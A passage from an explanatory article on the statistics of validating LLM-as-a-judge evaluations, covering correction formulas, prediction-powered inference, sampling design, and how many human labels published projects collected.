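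The correction gives 0.595 / 0.85 = 0.70 for English and 0.385 / 0.55 = 0.70 for the target language. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty from having limited numbers of both judged responses and human labels.

In practice, the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels. The number of rejected responses it needs to estimate a specificity of 0.60 to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, is

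$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} \approx 93$$

Since only 30% of responses are unacceptable, the team has to label about 310 randomly chosen responses to find 93 unacceptable ones. Even then, the corrected pass rate is imprecise. It would be 63% if specificity were 0.50 and 75% if it were 0.70.

Finding enough bad responses takes more labels when the chatbot is better. If 95% of its responses are acceptable, finding 93 bad ones takes about 1,860 labels. Planting errors produces bad responses with less labeling, but the judge may catch planted errors more or less often than the chatbot's own mistakes.

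The formula can even be less precise than using no judge. Lee and colleagues compared it with estimating the pass rate directly from the same human labels. When the pass rate is 50% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the formula to be more precise. At other pass rates, they must be higher. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on English chatbot comparisons, including Claude Opus 4.6, and none was accurate enough. On an easier English benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement.

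### Prediction-powered inference

A different method makes better use of a weak judge. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average on a large set of responses and adds the average difference between human and judge on the validation sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (H_k - J_k)$$

$J$ is the judge's label and $H$ is the human label, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Only the judge labels the first $n$ responses, while both the judge and people label a further $m$. In the target language, the judge accepts 78.5% of the $n = 5{,}000$ responses. In the validation sample of $m = 200$, people accept 140 and the judge accepts 157, so the average of $H - J$ is −17/200, or −8.5 percentage points. The estimated human acceptance rate is therefore 78.5 − 8.5 = 70%.

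The method gives the right answer on average however bad the judge is, provided the validation sample is random. A bad judge only makes the margin of error wider. According to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - (\theta - p)^2}{m}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses the judge accepts, $\theta$ the true pass rate and $d$ the discrepancy rate. The first part shrinks as the judge grades more responses, which is cheap. The second shrinks only with more human labels.

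The table applies these formulas to the example, with 5,000 judged responses and 200 human labels per language. The "worth" columns give the number of human labels that would produce the same margin of error without a judge.

| Method | English, margin | English, worth | Target language, margin | Target language, worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | 200 | ±6.4 points | 200 |
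| Correction formula | ±4.3 | 440 | ±8.4 | 113 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.8 | 570 | ±5.4 | 270 |
| The same, tuned | ±3.5 | 640 | ±5.1 | 313 |

The judge makes the human labels almost three times as valuable in English but only about a third more valuable in the target language, where labels are hardest to get. Having the judge grade more responses hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would raise the 270 only to 284.

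#### When the judge saves nothing

Without a judge, the variance is $\theta(1-\theta)/m$. If the judge has graded so many responses that the first part of its variance is negligible, it saves nothing once

$$d - (\theta - p)^2 \geq \theta(1-\theta)$$

This happens when the gaps between human and judge labels vary as much as the human labels. In the example, with 5,000 judged responses, it happens at a specificity of about 0.35. The correction formula stops being worthwhile at a much higher specificity, about 0.74.

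A judge is less likely to improve the estimate when the chatbot is good. If 95% of responses are acceptable, $\theta(1-\theta)$ is only 0.0475. Even the English judge has a higher discrepancy rate, 5.25%, so using it would make the estimate slightly worse.

Tuning fixes this by using only part of the judge's information:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{H} + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_{\text{large set}} - \bar{J}_{\text{validation}})$$

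$\bar{H}$ is the average human label, and the two $\bar{J}$ are the judge's averages on the large set and on the validation sample. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the untuned method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. Software picks the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance, which is about 0.81 for English and 0.66 for the target language. For the chatbot with a 95% pass rate, 200 English labels with the tuned method give the same precision as about 330 labels alone, whereas the untuned method makes them equivalent to slightly fewer than 200. In large samples, the tuned method is never less precise than the labels alone, and it gives no improvement only if the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, that is, if its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.

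For pass/fail labels there is an equivalent calculation that is easier to explain to managers. In the target language, people accept 84.7% of the responses that the judge accepts and 16.3% of those it rejects. The judge accepts 78.5% overall, so the pass rate is

$$0.785 \times 0.847 + 0.215 \times 0.163 = 0.70$$

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real English comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the tests used human labels for 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 per pair of models. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the confidence interval from the uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. The tuned method's 90% intervals contained it about 90% of the time but were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, and those from the correction formula were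 76 to 96 points wide.

The same 41 to 49 labels without a judge would give an interval of about 23 to 26 points, which suggests that these judges saved no human labelling. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbots only 68% of the time, and proposes leaving out verdicts that are likely to be unhelpful.

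A team planning for a margin of 5 points needs 323 human labels without a judge. With the tuned method and 5,000 judged responses, it needs about 96 in English and 206 in the target language. Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both provide free code, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a tool for small samples.

### Why error rates don't transfer

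A team with plenty of English labels may be tempted to use the English error rates everywhere. In the example, this would turn the target language's 78.5% into

$$\frac{0.785 + 0.90 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.806$$

The true rate is 70%, so the corrected estimate is less accurate than the judge's raw score. The team could not detect this from the English data. Fu and Liu found that judges were especially inconsistent in low-resource languages, so the error rates there probably do differ from those in English.

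The same problem arises when comparing chatbots. Suppose the team measures the judge's error rates on version 1 and reuses them for version 2. Version 2 is no better, but its mistakes are subtler, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The raw score rises from 78.5% to 81.5%, and the corrected score from 70% to 75.5%. The formula turns a false gain of 3 points into one of 5.5 because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.55 here. This divisor is smaller for weaker judges, so the formula magnifies their errors more.

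In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model and 1.38 for the other. Applying the judge's error rates for one model to both could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that made the wrong result seem certain. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model and reporting it with a confidence interval.

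Prediction-powered inference doesn't allow reuse either. If version 2 really is better and 85% of its responses are acceptable, the judge accepts 86.75%, and subtracting the old difference of 8.5 points gives 78%, which is far too low. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction formula still gives 85% here, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. But the team can't know that without labelling some of version 2's responses.

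What to recheck depends on what changed. If the company behind the judge updates its model, the team can run the new judge on the responses that people have already labelled, without any new human labelling. If the chatbot changes, its responses change too, and the team needs new labels for at least some of them. Recording the judge's exact version and prompt with each result helps the team notice when either has changed.

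### Drawing the sample

All these formulas require a random sample of the responses the team wants to describe. Labelling the first 200 responses, or the ones that looked interesting, does not meet this requirement.

Faults cluster within conversations, so 200 labels from 40 conversations provide less information than 200 independent labels. The team should draw whole conversations at random and prefer many short ones to a few long ones. To get a margin of error that accounts for the clustering, it can use the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. Fiedler advises resampling the same unit as in the original sample, which here is the whole conversation rather than the single response.

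Stratifying means drawing a set number from each group, such as each topic. This prevents a sample that happens to include hardly any questions about vaccination, and lets the team look more closely at small groups. If 5% of conversations are about emergencies, a random sample of 200 will include about ten of them. The team can draw 50 instead, but each must then count for only a fifth as much in the overall pass rate as it would have in the random sample.

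Forgetting the weights can badly distort the estimates, particularly when a team stratifies by the judge's verdict. Suppose it labels 100 responses that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected. In the target language, people would reject about 15 of the first hundred and 84 of the second. Without weights, the judge appears to have caught 84 of 99 bad responses, a specificity of 85%, when the true figure is 60%. The unweighted figure is too high because the judge accepts far more responses than it rejects, so each of the 15 misses represents several times as many responses as each of the 84 catches.

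Sampling the accepted responses is still useful in a safety test, as long as the team draws conclusions only about those responses. If people read 300 randomly chosen accepted responses and find none dangerous, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all accepted responses are dangerous. To show that fewer than 0.1% are dangerous, they would have to read about 3,000 and again find none.

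A team must also decide how many people should label each response. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) treats this as a trade-off within a fixed budget. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports on research that found majority-vote evaluations need many items with fewer raters each, while evaluations meant to capture the full range of opinion need more raters per item.

When estimating a pass rate, whether to label more responses once or fewer responses several times depends on how accurate the annotators are. Suppose the budget is 600 labels and the true pass rate is 70%. If annotators are right 95% of the time and make independent errors, one label on each of 600 responses gives a typical error of 2.8 points, compared with 3.3 points for three labels on each of 200. If they are right only 90% of the time, the typical error is 4.4 points with single labels and 3.5 with three. Labeling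 more responses reduces the random error, but only more labels per response can reduce the error that comes from wrong labels. Using the judge doesn't reduce that error, because both correction methods treat the human label as the truth.

### What other projects have done

Published projects vary widely in how much data they have people label. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had people check 5% of their responses. If that sample is split evenly across models and languages, it contains only 25 responses for each model in each language, and about five of those would be unsafe at the study's overall rate. That is too few to show whether the judge is more lenient towards one model's Nepali responses than another's.

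At the other extreme, Seah and colleagues had people annotate every task in the government institutes' test of agents and calculated the pass rates from those labels alone. The judges' mistakes therefore couldn't directly distort the pass rates, and the same labels allowed a comparison between judges and people. This approach is the safest and is affordable at 312 results per language, but it saves no human work, and a team would have to repeat the annotation for each new version of its chatbot.

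Some projects stay close to the minimum. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) used 100 pairs of answers per criterion for a Romanian test of systems that answer questions from documents. Gemini wrote one good and one deliberately flawed answer per pair, and both people and the LLM judge chose between them. If a judge picks the right answer in 90 of 100 pairs, its true accuracy is probably between 83% and 94%. This result only shows that the judge can recognise deliberate flaws when a good answer is next to the flawed one. It can't be used to estimate the specificity that the correction formula needs.

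Expert labels are even scarcer. *LEXam* (2025), a test based on law exams, ran the alternative annotator test with three legal experts and 50 answers. Its panel of LLM judges beat all three experts with no allowance, a strong result for such a small sample. *GreekBarBench* (2025) had two lawyers grade five models' answers to 87 questions from Greek bar exams. It reports 1,305 annotated samples, which appear to be three scores for each of 435 answers. Simpler tasks allow larger samples. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two Luxembourgish speakers each checked the name and date labels in 500 sentences in six hours, or about 43 seconds per sentence.

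The last column of the table shows how precisely each sample would measure raw agreement between judge and humans if that agreement were 80%. The calculation assumes the items are independent, which overstates the precision for *GreekBarBench*, where five answers share each question.

| Project | Items with human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* | 500 sentences | ±3.5 points |
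| *GreekBarBench* | 435 answers | ±3.8 |
| Seah and colleagues | 312 results per language | ±4.4 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | About 250 responses per language | ±5.0 |
| *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* | 100 pairs per criterion | ±7.8 |
| *LEXam* | 50 answers | ±11.1 |

The margin of error depends almost entirely on how many responses a project labels and hardly at all on how many the judge has graded, so the percentage labelled is a poor guide to the quality of validation. Labelling 5% of 60,000 responses gives 3,000 labels, which is a respectable check. Labelling 5% of the health team's 1,000 responses would give only 50, about 15 of them unacceptable if the pass rate is 70%.

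For the health team, 200 responses with three labels each would be a reasonable start in each language. Annotators in the Indian study by Watts and colleagues needed five minutes per item, so this would take 50 hours of native speakers' time per language. The labels would estimate the pass rate to within about 5 or 6 points, even if the judge is weak, and would be enough to run the alternative annotator test. Only about 60 of the responses would be bad, so the margin of error for specificity would be about 12 points. If another 50 hours are available, the team should use them on the language with the lowest specificity.
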